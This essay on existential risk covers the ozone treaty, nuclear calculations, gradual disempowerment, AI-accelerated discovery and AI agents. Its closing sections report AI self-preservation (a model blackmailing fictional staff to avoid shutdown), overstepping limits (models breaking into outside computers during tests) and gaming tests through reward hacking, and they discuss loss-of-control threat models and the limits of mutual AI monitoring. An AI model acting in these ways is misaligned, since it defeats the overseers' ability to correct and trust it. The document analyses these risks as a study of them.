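Some recent evidence does point that way. Connor (2026), in *Just when you thought it couldn't get worse*, describes a preprint by four climate scientists in Zurich and Leipzig who think natural variation had held down surface temperatures. If so, researchers who used the temperature record to choose between climate models would have favoured models that warm too little. Connor writes for a blog premised on the collapse of civilization, and the preprint covers warming while carbon dioxide is still rising, not the eventual total. The IPCC also based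 its range on several kinds of evidence, including ancient climates. The preprint is a reason to doubt the lower half of that range, but it does not justify returning to the old one-in-six chance of a sensitivity above 4.5°C.

Damage is the least understood of Ord's three steps, and he reported no comparable progress on it. *10 New Insights in Climate Science* (2026), Future Earth's yearly research review, concludes that economists have badly underestimated the harm from each extra tonne of carbon dioxide, in some cases by a factor of four. It also finds that the Earth is absorbing heat faster and that some sea-level rise is now irreversible. Even so, most estimates of the economic loss from 3°C of warming are far below half of world output, Bostrom's threshold for devastation. Bostrom thought climate change would have threatened civilization only if several things had been worse, for example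 if fossil fuels had been cheaper and more abundant, clean energy had been harder to develop, and nobody could have cooled the planet artificially. Climate change could still make other catastrophes more likely, by ruining harvests or driving nuclear-armed neighbours to fight over water.

### How people saved the ozone layer

Countries have dealt with one global problem of this kind almost completely. In 1928 Thomas Midgley, an engineer working for General Motors, helped develop chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) as a coolant for refrigerators. The existing coolants were poisonous or flammable, and CFCs were neither. Manufacturers soon used them in air conditioners, spray cans and foam too.

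In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland worked out what happens to CFCs after their release. These compounds are so stable that they drift intact into the stratosphere, where ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms. Each atom can destroy around 100,000 molecules of ozone, the gas that shields living things from most of that light. In 1985 British scientists reported that more than a third of the springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had disappeared.

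Governments signed the Montreal Protocol two years later, before scientists had fully settled the cause of the Antarctic hole. At first it required them only to halve production of the main CFCs by the end of the century, but they soon tightened it, and rich countries stopped almost all production by 1996. Every member of the United Nations has joined. Ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world and about 2066 over Antarctica. NASA scientists simulated a world without the treaty and found that two-thirds of the ozone layer would have been gone by 2065.

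Several things made this possible. A few dozen companies made nearly all the CFCs, and the largest, DuPont, came to support limits because it expected to sell the substitutes. Consumers could switch without giving up their refrigerators. Treaty members restricted CFC trade with non-members, so countries had little to gain by staying out. Rich countries also paid poorer ones to convert their factories. Cheating can be detected by measuring CFCs in the atmosphere. In 2018 scientists noticed that the level of one banned CFC was declining more slowly than it should have been, and they traced much of the excess to eastern China. Those emissions then fell sharply.

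A similar treaty for carbon dioxide would be far harder to agree on, because fossil fuels supply about four-fifths of the world's energy, and millions of businesses and several governments depend on selling them. Even so, the cheap substitutes, solar and wind power, have grown faster than even the most optimistic forecasts, according to the UN summary in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026).

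CFCs were a hidden hazard as well as a slow one, since 46 years passed between Midgley's invention and the first warning. Paul Crutzen, who shared a Nobel Prize with Molina and Rowland, later considered what would have happened if industry had used bromine in its coolants instead of chlorine, which is far less destructive to ozone. He thought there would have been an ozone hole everywhere and all year round by the 1970s, probably before anyone understood the chemistry well enough to explain it.

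### Two calculations

In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller wondered whether an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere. The explosion would be hotter than anything that had ever happened on Earth, perhaps hot enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei in the air. If that fusion released enough heat to make the surrounding nitrogen fuse too, the reaction would spread around the planet. Robert Oppenheimer, who later ran the Los Alamos laboratory, told his superior and ordered calculations.

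The physicists asked whether burning air would gain energy from fusion faster than it lost energy as radiation. They found that it would always lose energy faster, so any such fire would go out. The first bomb test, in July 1945, confirmed this. A year later Teller and two colleagues wrote up the argument. They concluded that ignition was not a realistic danger, but recommended more work because the reasoning was complicated and lacked good experimental data. Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, told the novelist Pearl Buck in 1959 that he would have stopped the project if the chance had been above about three in a million. Hans Bethe, who had checked Teller's idea, denied that there had ever been such odds, because he thought ignition was impossible.

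On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Its designers expected a yield of 6 megatons and were confident it would fall between 4 and 8. The actual yield was 15 megatons, about a thousand times that of the Hiroshima bomb.

The mistake was about the fuel, which contained two forms of lithium. When a neutron hits lithium-6, it makes tritium, a heavy form of hydrogen that fuses easily. The designers assumed that lithium-7, which made up more than half of the lithium, would hardly react. But a fast enough neutron splits lithium-7 into helium, tritium and a free neutron, which can continue the reaction. The bomb therefore had much more usable fuel than they had calculated. Radioactive ash fell on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died within months.

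The range of 4 to 8 megatons allowed for errors in the quantities the scientists had used, but not for a reaction they had left out of the calculation. Bostrom notes that people were lucky the mistake was in this calculation and not in the one about the atmosphere, which came from the same small community of bomb physicists.

### When the calculation is the weak point

Ord, Rafaela Hillerbrand and Anders Sandberg drew out the general lesson in 2010. If a calculation puts the probability of a disaster at one in a billion, that is the probability only if the calculation is sound. The full probability is:

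P(disaster) = P(disaster | sound) × P(sound) + P(disaster | flawed) × P(flawed)

Suppose there is one chance in a thousand that the calculation contains a serious flaw, and that if it does, the chance of disaster is also one in a thousand. The possibility of a flaw then adds one in a million to the risk, a thousand times the one in a billion that the scientists calculated. Refining their estimate to one in a trillion would make almost no difference to the total risk.

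A separate argument helps much more. When people worried that particle colliders might destroy the Earth, physicists had theoretical reasons for thinking it impossible. They could also point to cosmic rays, which have struck the Moon at higher energies for billions of years without destroying it. If each argument has one chance in a thousand of being flawed, and the flaws are independent, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million.

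This reasoning is easy to abuse, because nobody can measure the probability of disaster given an unknown flaw, and anyone who picks a large enough number can argue against any experiment. It works best as a limit on confidence in risk estimates. Someone who puts the odds of disaster at one in a billion is claiming to be wrong about such things far less often than scientists have been.

A company that tests an AI model before releasing it is in a similar position. If the tests suggest a one in a million chance of catastrophe, but there is a one in a hundred chance that they missed the behaviour that matters, the company's main uncertainty is whether its tests are reliable. The bomb physicists at least had a well-tested theory of how hot gases lose energy, whereas no comparable theory predicts what a large AI model will do in a new situation.

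### AI harms that build up

Most warnings about AI and extinction concern a sudden loss of control. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Kasirzadeh (2024) calls this the decisive hypothesis and contrasts it with an accumulative one. On the accumulative view, many smaller disruptions weaken society over years, until a shock it would once have survived causes an irreversible collapse. She compares this to greenhouse gas emissions, which seem minor individually but not in total.

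Her illustration is set in 2040. AI has eliminated nearly 40 per cent of the jobs that existed before 2025. People distrust the news because of convincing fakes. Governments watch their citizens constantly, and criminals can break into household devices. An AI-driven cyberattack then cuts off electricity on three continents. Markets crash and people riot. Governments are too distrustful and distracted to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

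Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilizations have collapsed without humanity dying out. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, and cites how quickly Covid disrupted economies and supply chains everywhere. That is a good reason to expect a collapse to spread, but it does not show that it would be permanent. Supply chains recovered from Covid within a few years, partly because the same connections let countries share vaccines and goods. Her scenario also depends on an enormous cyberattack and on wars, so it better illustrates how AI could make sudden disasters harder to survive than how AI could cause a catastrophe without them.

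### Gradual disempowerment

*Position* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) describes a slower route that needs no triggering disaster. Economies, governments and cultures have served people tolerably well partly because they needed people to run them. A government funded by taxes on workers has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and reasonably content. If most of its revenue came from AI companies, and AI systems staffed its offices and police, that reason would weaken. The same could happen with firms that no longer need employees and with media written by AI systems.

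In this account, the damage does not require any AI system to seize power. A bank might let a model approve loans because it makes fewer mistakes than the staff, a ministry might let one draft regulations, and a court might let one summarize evidence. Each decision may be sensible, but after twenty years there may be nobody left at these institutions who can do the work or judge whether the model does it well. Kulveit and colleagues therefore think that making each AI system follow its designers' intentions would not be enough to prevent this.

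Competition could force reluctant organizations to hand control to AI. Suppose two firms start out the same size. One lets AI run everything and grows by 10 per cent a year, while the other keeps people in charge and grows by 8 per cent. After thirty years, the more cautious firm's share of their combined size has fallen from a half to 37 per cent, and it keeps falling. But if keeping people in charge shrinks the firm by a tenth once and doesn't slow its growth, its share stays at about 47 per cent. Much of the disagreement about gradual disempowerment is about which of these cases is closer to the truth. Supervision that needs people to read and approve every decision seems likely to slow growth permanently, while developing a reliable way to build trustworthy AI would mostly set a firm back once.

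The change may also be hard to notice while it happens. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models in practice, suggests that people will compete against teams of humans and AI before they compete against AI alone. If those teams are more efficient but their work reflects people's values less well, economically important work could drift away from what people want while humans still nominally do it.

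Losing influence is an existential catastrophe only if the loss is permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* counts disempowerment as permanent when people have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic way ever to regain it. A country that had handed most of its administration to AI but could still vote to take it back would not fully meet either condition.

### Would people let it happen?

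*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* objects that people would still own capital. If AI systems did all the work and earned no wages, all income would go to these owners. If AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax them. The owners would also pay for news and entertainment, which would limit how far culture could turn against human interests. On this view, most people could lose their influence, but a small group would keep theirs.

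The critic finds it hard to see how that group could lose power too. It would consist of dozens of presidents and chief executives who control AI, each with truthful AI advisers to warn them of what was coming. If the advisers were not truthful, the problem would be the familiar one of AI systems with the wrong aims. The critic guesses that everybody losing power despite well-behaved AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from badly behaved AI.

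This argument is more persuasive about the label than about the danger. A world in which a few dozen people permanently hold all the power might well count as an existential catastrophe, and gradual disempowerment would be one way to reach it without a coup. The critic accepts this, and also sketches a version of gradual disempowerment in which people prefer AI systems that flatter them and play down distant risks. The critic found that version more convincing than expected.

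The philosopher Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, makes a different complaint, that both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit include feedback that makes matters worse but leave out feedback that would slow the decline. People who lose their jobs or their say in politics tend to organize, strike and vote, and Jedlička finds it implausible that whole societies would slide into disaster without resisting. He is probably right that the decline would not be smooth. But resistance is not always a safeguard, and he expects that fear of advanced AI could itself cause serious social conflict.

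The critic also argues that a slow problem gives people time to understand and fix it. The ozone layer supports this, but climate change shows that people may not use that time well. Scientists had clearly warned governments about global warming by the end of the 1980s, and after decades of insufficient action, the UN now regards a breach of the 1.5°C limit as unavoidable. Every five more years of emissions at the current rate adds about 0.1°C to peak warming, according to Eco-Business' *Countries' climate plans point to 2.6°C*. Future Earth blames part of the delay on organized obstruction, and companies that profit from replacing people would have similar reasons to obstruct action.

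Gradual disempowerment resembles climate change in its incentives, since in both cases anyone who holds back alone loses out. But it would be harder to correct. Climate change leaves intact the powers to vote, strike and collect taxes, so a country with a failed climate policy can still elect a better government. Gradual disempowerment would weaken those powers. Strikes achieve nothing once employers no longer need workers, and officials who rely on AI for their information might not learn that anything was wrong.

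This damage is also harder to measure than climate change. Scientists can add up every country's emissions in tonnes, but lost jobs, fake videos and automated courts have no common unit. Kasirzadeh proposes a network of regulators who would each watch one sector and share what they find, much as financial regulators look for trouble spreading between banks. They could start with simple measures, such as how much of a government's revenue still comes from people's work, how often officials overrule an AI system's advice, and whether a hospital or tax office could function for a week with its AI switched off.

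## How AI speeds up the discovery of dangerous technology

People developed nuclear fission, CFCs and genetic engineering without AI, and governments often took decades to deal with the consequences. AI could greatly shorten the time between such discoveries. The physicist Michael Nielsen, who co-wrote the standard textbook on quantum computing, thinks this is the main danger from advanced AI. He had spent most of his career trying to speed up science, but by 2023 he had begun to doubt whether that was a good idea, as he explained in *Brief remarks on some of my creative interests*.

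### Nielsen's argument

Nielsen makes his case in *ASI existential risk* (2025) and *Which Future?* (2026). It has four steps:

1. Deep understanding of nature is dual use, meaning that people can use it for both benefit and harm.
2. AI speeds up understanding.
3. People therefore come sooner upon dangers that nature already contains.
4. Defences that depend on institutions do not speed up by the same amount.

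Nielsen's main example of dual use is quantum mechanics, which helped to produce modern electronics and much of molecular biology, and also nuclear weapons. He doubts that anyone could have had the benefits without the weapons. In biology, the benefits and dangers are often even more closely connected. Gene therapies use modified viruses to carry genes into a patient's cells, so their designers have to learn how a virus gets past the immune system and what makes it harmful. Someone who can reduce the harm can often increase it. Nielsen admits that this is only a rule of thumb, and he considers it an open question whether deeper understanding tends to produce more good than harm. Von Neumann had said much the same about the link between useful and harmful techniques. Nielsen extends the point to understanding itself, such as knowledge of how immunity works, which is much harder for a government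 to ban than a weapon.

Some dangers exist in nature long before anyone suspects them. The lithium in the Castle Bravo bomb would have reacted as it did whatever its designers believed. In the early 2000s, biologists accidentally made a mousepox virus that could kill even vaccinated mice. Admiral William Leahy, who had taught physics and chemistry, assured President Truman "as an expert in explosives" that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen finds Leahy's mistake understandable, because two lumps of metal, each light enough for one person to carry, do not look as if they could destroy a city. Only someone who knew a good deal of recent physics would have expected them to.

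Nielsen accepts that people usually cope with new dangers as they arise. He thinks that for every case like asbestos or leaded petrol, there are thousands of inventions whose early problems existing institutions largely overcame. If AI were not coming, he would leave the worry to later generations. But AI can speed up discovery without speeding up responses such as laws, vaccines and building codes, which require many people to agree and then act.

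These dangers would remain even if AI systems were perfectly obedient, because an obedient system would still give great power to whoever used it, and another group could build one with fewer safeguards. Nielsen therefore distrusts much of the work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. He argues that this work makes AI more attractive to customers and so brings dangerous discoveries closer, and he fears that many people doing it at OpenAI and Anthropic have made human extinction more likely. That conclusion holds only if the danger from faster discovery outweighs the danger from AI that nobody can control. Nielsen believes it does, but he does not estimate the size of either danger.

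### Recipes for ruin

The worst thing AI could help people find is what Nielsen calls a recipe for ruin. In *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (2024), he defines it as a simple, cheap recipe that one person or a small group, with typical education and resources, could follow to do catastrophic damage to humanity. Bostrom's easy nukes would qualify. Nobody knows of a real one. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is broader than the claim that such recipes exist, because it also covers weapons that only a superpower could build, but Nielsen treats the two as the same.

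Nielsen's candidates include engineered viruses, mirror bacteria, antimatter bombs and tiny machines that copy themselves. He points out that something similar to these machines has appeared on Earth at least twice, though they sound like science fiction. Life began as chemistry that copied itself. About 2.4 billion years ago, microbes that had evolved photosynthesis filled the air with oxygen, which he says suffocated most other organisms.

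Whether a recipe would work depends partly on circumstances. A virus might devastate one population but barely affect another that was already immune. The order of inventions matters too, because long-range missiles would have been less frightening if somebody had built an effective shield first. Nielsen calls a recipe "dominant" if it would be extremely hard to defend against in any circumstances. The only protection against a dominant recipe would be to avoid the research that leads to it.

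He thinks people will probably find recipes for ruin if science continues under its present institutions, and that superintelligence would greatly hasten this. He offers little direct evidence, partly for the good reason that any route to catastrophe people can already describe did not take a superhuman intelligence to find. He also notes that physicists and chemists tend to find the idea plausible while economists tend not to, which he attributes to the scientists' better sense of how much power is hidden in matter. An equally possible explanation is that economists have a better sense of how much it costs to turn an idea into something that works.

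The argument about speed also applies to technologies that are not recipes for ruin. A new weapon that required fifty specialists and a large budget, for example, could still be very dangerous, and AI could bring it forward by decades.

Nielsen's 2026 essay also improves on the vulnerable world hypothesis by treating vulnerability as a matter of degree. In 1900 the great powers could cause enormous destruction but could not threaten humanity's survival. By 1960 they plausibly could, using a sizeable share of the world's resources. He argues that as of 2026, biological engineering has plausibly put world-changing destruction within reach of much smaller groups at much lower cost. Bostrom's undated version is nearly impossible to refute, but researchers can check Nielsen's gradually by estimating how many people could kill a million others, what it would cost them and how long it would take,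 and tracking whether those estimates get worse.

### A century in a decade

How much faster discovery becomes depends on how much research AI can do. Amodei describes a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of 50 million AIs that each think ten times as fast as a person. Even if their thinking were only as good as an ordinary researcher's, they would do fifty times as much of it as the world's roughly ten million researchers combined. They would have no bodies, but Amodei expects them to direct laboratory equipment and robots, and to give instructions to people online. He acknowledges that the slowness of the physical world might hold them back.

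The philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse make the fullest case for a great acceleration in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), which argues that AI will probably produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. Human research effort grows by about 4 per cent a year. When they wrote, the cost of running a model of a given ability was falling about tenfold a year, and the computing power available to run models was growing about 2.5 times a year. Together, these trends would let companies run about 25 times as many AI systems as researchers each year as they had the year before. This hardly matters at first, because AI contributes so little to research. Once AI does as much research as people do, which they expect within two decades, total research effort starts to grow at AI's rate.

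Research progress grows more slowly than research effort, because researchers duplicate each other's work and make the easy discoveries first. Allowing for this, MacAskill and Moorhouse calculate that a century of progress in a decade would take about a 600-fold increase in research effort, or nearly doubling it every year. In their cautious scenario, AI research effort grows fivefold each year once it has caught up with human effort. At that rate it would grow almost ten-million-fold in a decade, so growth could be much slower and still reach the 600-fold increase.

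*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* illustrates a century of technological progress in a decade by compressing the years from 1925 to 2025 into ten. Scientists discover nuclear fission in 1926 and test a bomb about 200 days later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer an ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, later wrote that a decision within 24 hours would have been quite different and much riskier. People would not speed up along with the technology, so it would be as if everyone were awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day.

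MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this speed-up to raise the yearly risk of a global catastrophe for many years. Some of the dangers they list would come from mass production rather than discovery. They calculate that lethal, insect-sized drones, one for every person on Earth, would fit inside a large aircraft hangar. If robots could build factories that built more robots, a country might also expand its nuclear arsenal far beyond the Cold War peak. They think today's arsenals are unlikely to cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, but that much larger ones might.

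How much AI speeds up discovery depends largely on whether AI can improve AI. Better models might find out how to make even better ones without more chips. Progress would keep accelerating only if each doubling of research effort at least doubled the models' performance. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the chance of this is roughly even.

### Measured speed-ups

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, has gathered some evidence about AI's effect on AI research. From August to October 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic, where they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and AI use. They concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

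Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's central estimate that Anthropic was improving its models at 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a 95 per cent range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from every developer gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80 per cent of the acceleration. If so, Anthropic would have sped up only about 1.2-fold without AI.

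Outsiders cannot check much of this. METR reported in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers go faster. In a review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research.

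A twofold speed-up is large, but far below the tenfold one MacAskill and Moorhouse describe. The twofold figure also comes from AI research, which suits AI unusually well because researchers can run experiments on a computer and score the results automatically.

Another way to measure progress is by the length of the tasks models can complete. In March 2025, MacAskill and Moorhouse reported that this length had been doubling roughly every seven months for tasks related to machine learning. They estimated that if the trend continued, within three to six years AI could automate many cognitive tasks that take a human expert up to a month. They warned that such tests use self-contained tasks with quick feedback, whereas real researchers have to decide what is worth studying and often wait days for an experiment to finish.

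In mathematics, AI now does more than help researchers work faster. In January 2026, Amodei wrote that models were beginning to make progress on unsolved problems. *AI's Math Breakthroughs Knock on Encryption's Door* (Parekh, 2026) reports that by December AI had produced a run of proofs on some of the hardest questions in the field, from the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow to VP versus VNP, a question about the limits of efficient calculation. This is strong evidence that AI can speed up understanding, at least where a machine can check the answer.

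### The flaws in encryption

Most new mathematics is harmless, but in December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that their researchers had found some that might help people break codes.

Much of the internet's encryption depends on problems that are easy to create but very hard to solve. For example, a computer can easily multiply two enormous prime numbers, but nobody has published a practical way to recover the primes from their product. Someone who found one could read other people's messages and forge the digital signatures that prove a software update is genuine.

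Anthropic published the first results in July 2026. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack on HAWK, a proposed signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers, and a faster attack on a weakened version of AES, the most widely used cipher for scrambling data. Neither attack affected a system in use. Claude did the HAWK research in about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*.

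The later findings are more serious. In a joint statement on 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The companies said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, had always existed, and posed no immediate threat to the public. They had told the US government, restricted access to the findings, and decided not to publish their methods, and they did not name the affected algorithms. They said they were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

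This is very close to what Nielsen predicted. AI found a danger that already existed, and nobody needed a laboratory or a rare material. The statement also describes the discoveries as separate. If two companies found such weaknesses within months of each other, a third could do the same without stealing anything, so keeping the findings secret may delay this only briefly.

On 2 December, the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the US government, called the discoveries "a significant threat". The same day, the NSA and two other bodies said in a joint notice that they had found no immediate and widespread threat. Reuters could not at first reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026). *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) suggests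 how both could be true. VandeHei reports that the companies have not broken the encryption, but think they plausibly could with enough computing power.

The New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their research on cryptography and leave any further work to a small team in close contact with the agency. Faisal (2026), in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*, adds that the request came weeks before the public warning. VandeHei writes that it is unclear whether all the companies agreed, and that some intelligence officials feared China might steal the work. Barrett (2026), in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI*, writes that the NSA has since disputed these reports. The companies announced no pause in their statement.

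Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for helping to found modern cryptography, welcomed caution about publishing dangerous results but argued against slowing the research itself (*In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*, 2026). Cryptographers trust a system because many people have tried to break it and failed. She wrote that nobody can confine mathematics to one country or a few laboratories, so a pause by responsible researchers would not stop an adversary from making the same discovery. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument is standard in her field and does not depend on that.

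The argument is persuasive for cryptography because finding a weakness is the first step towards repairing it, and in this case the repair already exists. Cryptographers had spent years preparing for quantum computers, and NIST, the US standards agency, published the first replacement standards in 2024. These standards rely on different mathematics, which the companies say does not share the weaknesses. Matthew Green, another cryptographer, had written in July that there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at codebreaking, since the world was already changing its codes (quoted in Willison, 2026).

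Biology has no such easy fix. Discovering a more dangerous virus does not provide a vaccine against it, and people's immune systems can't be updated remotely the way software can. So Goldwasser's reasoning does not apply to every kind of dangerous knowledge. Even in cryptography, a short pause could be worthwhile if only two or three companies can make these discoveries, because defenders could use the extra months to change their systems.

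They need those months to change their codes. According to Parekh, governments had set deadlines for the change running to 2035, eleven years after the first standards, which supports Nielsen's view that institutions are slow. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, so fear can speed up an organization a great deal, at least one with plenty of money and engineers. A hospital with twenty-year-old equipment will find it harder. Changing the codes also doesn't protect old messages, since anyone who has recorded them can wait until they become readable.

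Broken encryption would be expensive and disruptive, but it is not a recipe for ruin. The world was also lucky that it had already been preparing replacements to guard against a different threat. On 30 November Anthropic published AI-assisted findings about lattices, the mathematics behind some of the leading replacements. Goldwasser judged that the new attack would need an astronomically powerful quantum computer and that it did not affect the more conservative designs. If a later discovery broke the replacements, there might be nothing ready to take their place.

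### What thinking cannot hurry

Developing weapons takes materials, experiments and time, whereas mathematics can be done without a laboratory. More than four-fifths of the Manhattan Project's budget went on the plants that made enriched uranium and plutonium, and only about 4 per cent on Los Alamos, where the physicists designed the bombs. AI equivalent to a country of geniuses could have replaced Los Alamos, but the project would still have needed the plants.

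Suppose a weapon takes four years of thinking and six years of building and testing to develop. If AI makes the thinking ten times faster, the total falls only from ten years to 6.4. It could not fall below six years even if the thinking took no time. With the same tenfold speedup, a ten-year project that consists entirely of thinking, such as a mathematical proof, would take one year.

Checking a discovery can also be slow. In *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026), Green explains that the HAWK attack was extremely easy to verify, because anyone could run the code and see whether it recovered the secret keys. The AES result was harder to verify, because even when a computer has checked a proof, experts have to make sure it proves the right statement. Someone with a new design for a pathogen or a reactor has to build it to find out whether it works, and if it fails, they may not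 know why.

Nielsen takes this objection seriously. Science depends on many facts that people have to observe, sometimes over years, so he accepts that an army of super-Einsteins might help less than enthusiasts expect. He thinks AI would remove many of today's obstacles, for example by using robots to gather data, but would then run into new ones.

MacAskill and Moorhouse give two main replies. The first is that AI could spend the equivalent of millions of years choosing the most useful experiments, so researchers would need fewer of them. In the example above, halving the building and testing would cut the project to 3.4 years. This seems right for research that now involves a lot of trial and error, but equipment such as centrifuges would still run at the same speed. The second reply is that overall progress is an average across fields, so mathematics, computing and simulation could supply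 a century's worth even if medicine and particle physics stood still. That may be true, but the danger depends on which fields advance. If all the progress came in mathematics and software, people would face a lot of trouble with encryption and hacking, but hardly any new bombs or diseases.

The objection is therefore strongest for nuclear weapons, which need scarce materials, and weakest for software. Biology is somewhere in between. Its materials are cheap, but the experiments are slow, and in the best trial so far, novices in a laboratory gained little from AI's help.

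In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan look at what happens after a discovery. They accept that AI is transformative and will keep improving quickly, and they take seriously the prospect that it will automate AI research. But they argue that its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organizations change. They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and its performance on open-ended ones. The results in mathematics fit this gap well, as does METR's estimate, which covers only well-specified tasks.

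Their argument works better for the economy than for weapons. A bank that adopts AI has to retrain its staff, satisfy its regulator and connect the new system to software from the 1980s. An attacker has no regulator to satisfy. But vaccines, safer buildings and new encryption protect people only once organizations have adopted them. Slow adoption could therefore delay defence more than attack, which was Nielsen's fourth step. Armies are large organizations too, though, so slow adoption should also delay new weapons that only a state can build and deploy.

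### How to tell who is right

The most useful evidence would come from laboratories. If AI is about to compress decades of physical science into years, the time from proposing a new drug, material or organism to having a tested version should start to fall several-fold, and specialists should begin reporting discoveries that surprise them as much as fission surprised physicists in the 1930s. If AI keeps producing many mathematical proofs but those times hardly change, the sceptics are right that laboratory work is the obstacle.

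METR's estimate is worth repeating at other companies and on open-ended research. If the speed-up grew from twofold to fourfold and AI still caused most of it, that would support MacAskill and Moorhouse. If it levelled off once AI was writing nearly all the code, that would suggest AI could not speed up the remaining work.

Encryption will provide an early test of whether institutions can keep up. Kapoor and his colleagues' view would gain support if attackers took years to turn the new mathematics into working attacks, and Nielsen's would gain support if they did so before most hospitals, banks and governments had replaced their encryption. Figures on how many businesses use AI would help much less, because a small group could use a dangerous discovery without waiting for others to adopt AI.

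## AI systems as independent actors, and the race to build them

When AI speeds up a dangerous discovery, people still decide what to do with it. That may not be true of AI agents, which carry out long tasks and choose each step themselves. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both found that their models had broken into other organizations' computers during tests, although nobody had asked them to attack real targets.

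### Attacks without an attacker

An AI agent that finds one route to its goal blocked can look for another, and the people who set the goal may not foresee which route it will take. A nuclear warhead, by contrast, does nothing until somebody launches it. A few older inventions, such as a landmine or an escaped virus, can do harm without further orders, but a landmine can't search for a target and a virus can't plan a way around a quarantine.

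Most arguments about dangerous technology rely on assumptions about human motives. When Pinker bet against a biological catastrophe, he relied on how few people want senseless destruction. Bostrom also assumes a human range of motives. Even if these arguments are right about people, they could fail to cover a danger from AI, because an AI system with the wrong aims might carry out an attack that no human wanted. Such an attack would begin as an accident in training, but it would be harder to stop than most accidents because the system would keep trying when people got in its way.

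Rare bad behaviour could also matter more in machines than in people. Suppose companies run 100 million agent tasks a day, and a model does something seriously harmful without being told to in one task in a billion. That would happen about once every ten days. Violent people mostly act at different times and for unrelated reasons, but every copy of a model has the same faults, so whatever triggers harmful behaviour in one copy could trigger it in thousands.

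Shared faults also make it harder to use AI systems to keep each other in check. Suppose ten systems watch one another, and each has a 10 per cent chance of being untrustworthy. If those chances are independent, the chance that all ten are untrustworthy is one in ten billion. If all ten are versions of the same model, that chance may be close to 10 per cent. Amodei worries about this because AI companies use similar training methods, and many systems may derive from a few base models.

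Deterrence may not work on AI systems as it does on people. Governments deter people by threatening to take away things nearly everyone wants to keep, such as life, freedom and money. A developer could threaten to delete an AI system, and a system that had to keep running to achieve its aims would have a reason to avoid deletion. But it could do that either by behaving well or by preventing anyone from deleting it. In one laboratory test that Amodei describes, researchers told Claude that it was about to be shut down, and it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled its shutdown.

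Policing AI systems would be harder than policing people in some ways and easier in others. Nobody can arrest a program, and one that had copied itself to other computers might be in many places at once. But a company can record everything its model does, rerun it from any moment with the evidence changed, and replace every copy with a corrected version. It can do this only while it controls the computers that run the model.

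Developers can also try to choose an AI system's motives. Bostrom thinks changing the range of human motives holds only limited promise as a way to protect a vulnerable world, but shaping motives is a large part of the plan for making AI safe. Anthropic trains Claude on a long document about the values and character it should have, and Amodei hoped that by the end of 2026 Claude would almost never go against the document's spirit. If that kind of training works reliably, AI agents could be much safer than people with the same abilities.

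### How people could lose control

An AI system could take control from people only if it could outdo them at some activities that bring power, such as breaking into computers, making money, persuading people or designing weapons. It would not need a body if it could get people to act for it or take over existing machines, such as self-driving cars. Nobody knows how capable it would have to be to take control.

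A capable system is dangerous in this way only if its aims differ from the ones people meant it to have. Engineers shape a model's aims indirectly, by rewarding behaviour they like, and different aims can produce the same behaviour. Suppose they reward a model whenever the program it writes passes a set of tests. The model might learn to write programs that work, or just to make the tests pass. Nobody could tell which it had learned until it found a way to pass the tests with a program that didn't work.

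Cheating of this sort is common, and it can lead to other destructive behavior in ways few people would predict. Amodei recounts an experiment in which researchers told Claude not to cheat but trained it on tasks where cheating was possible. Claude cheated, apparently concluded that it was a bad person, and began to behave destructively in other ways. The solution was also hard to predict. The researchers told Claude to cheat whenever it could, because this would help them understand the tasks.

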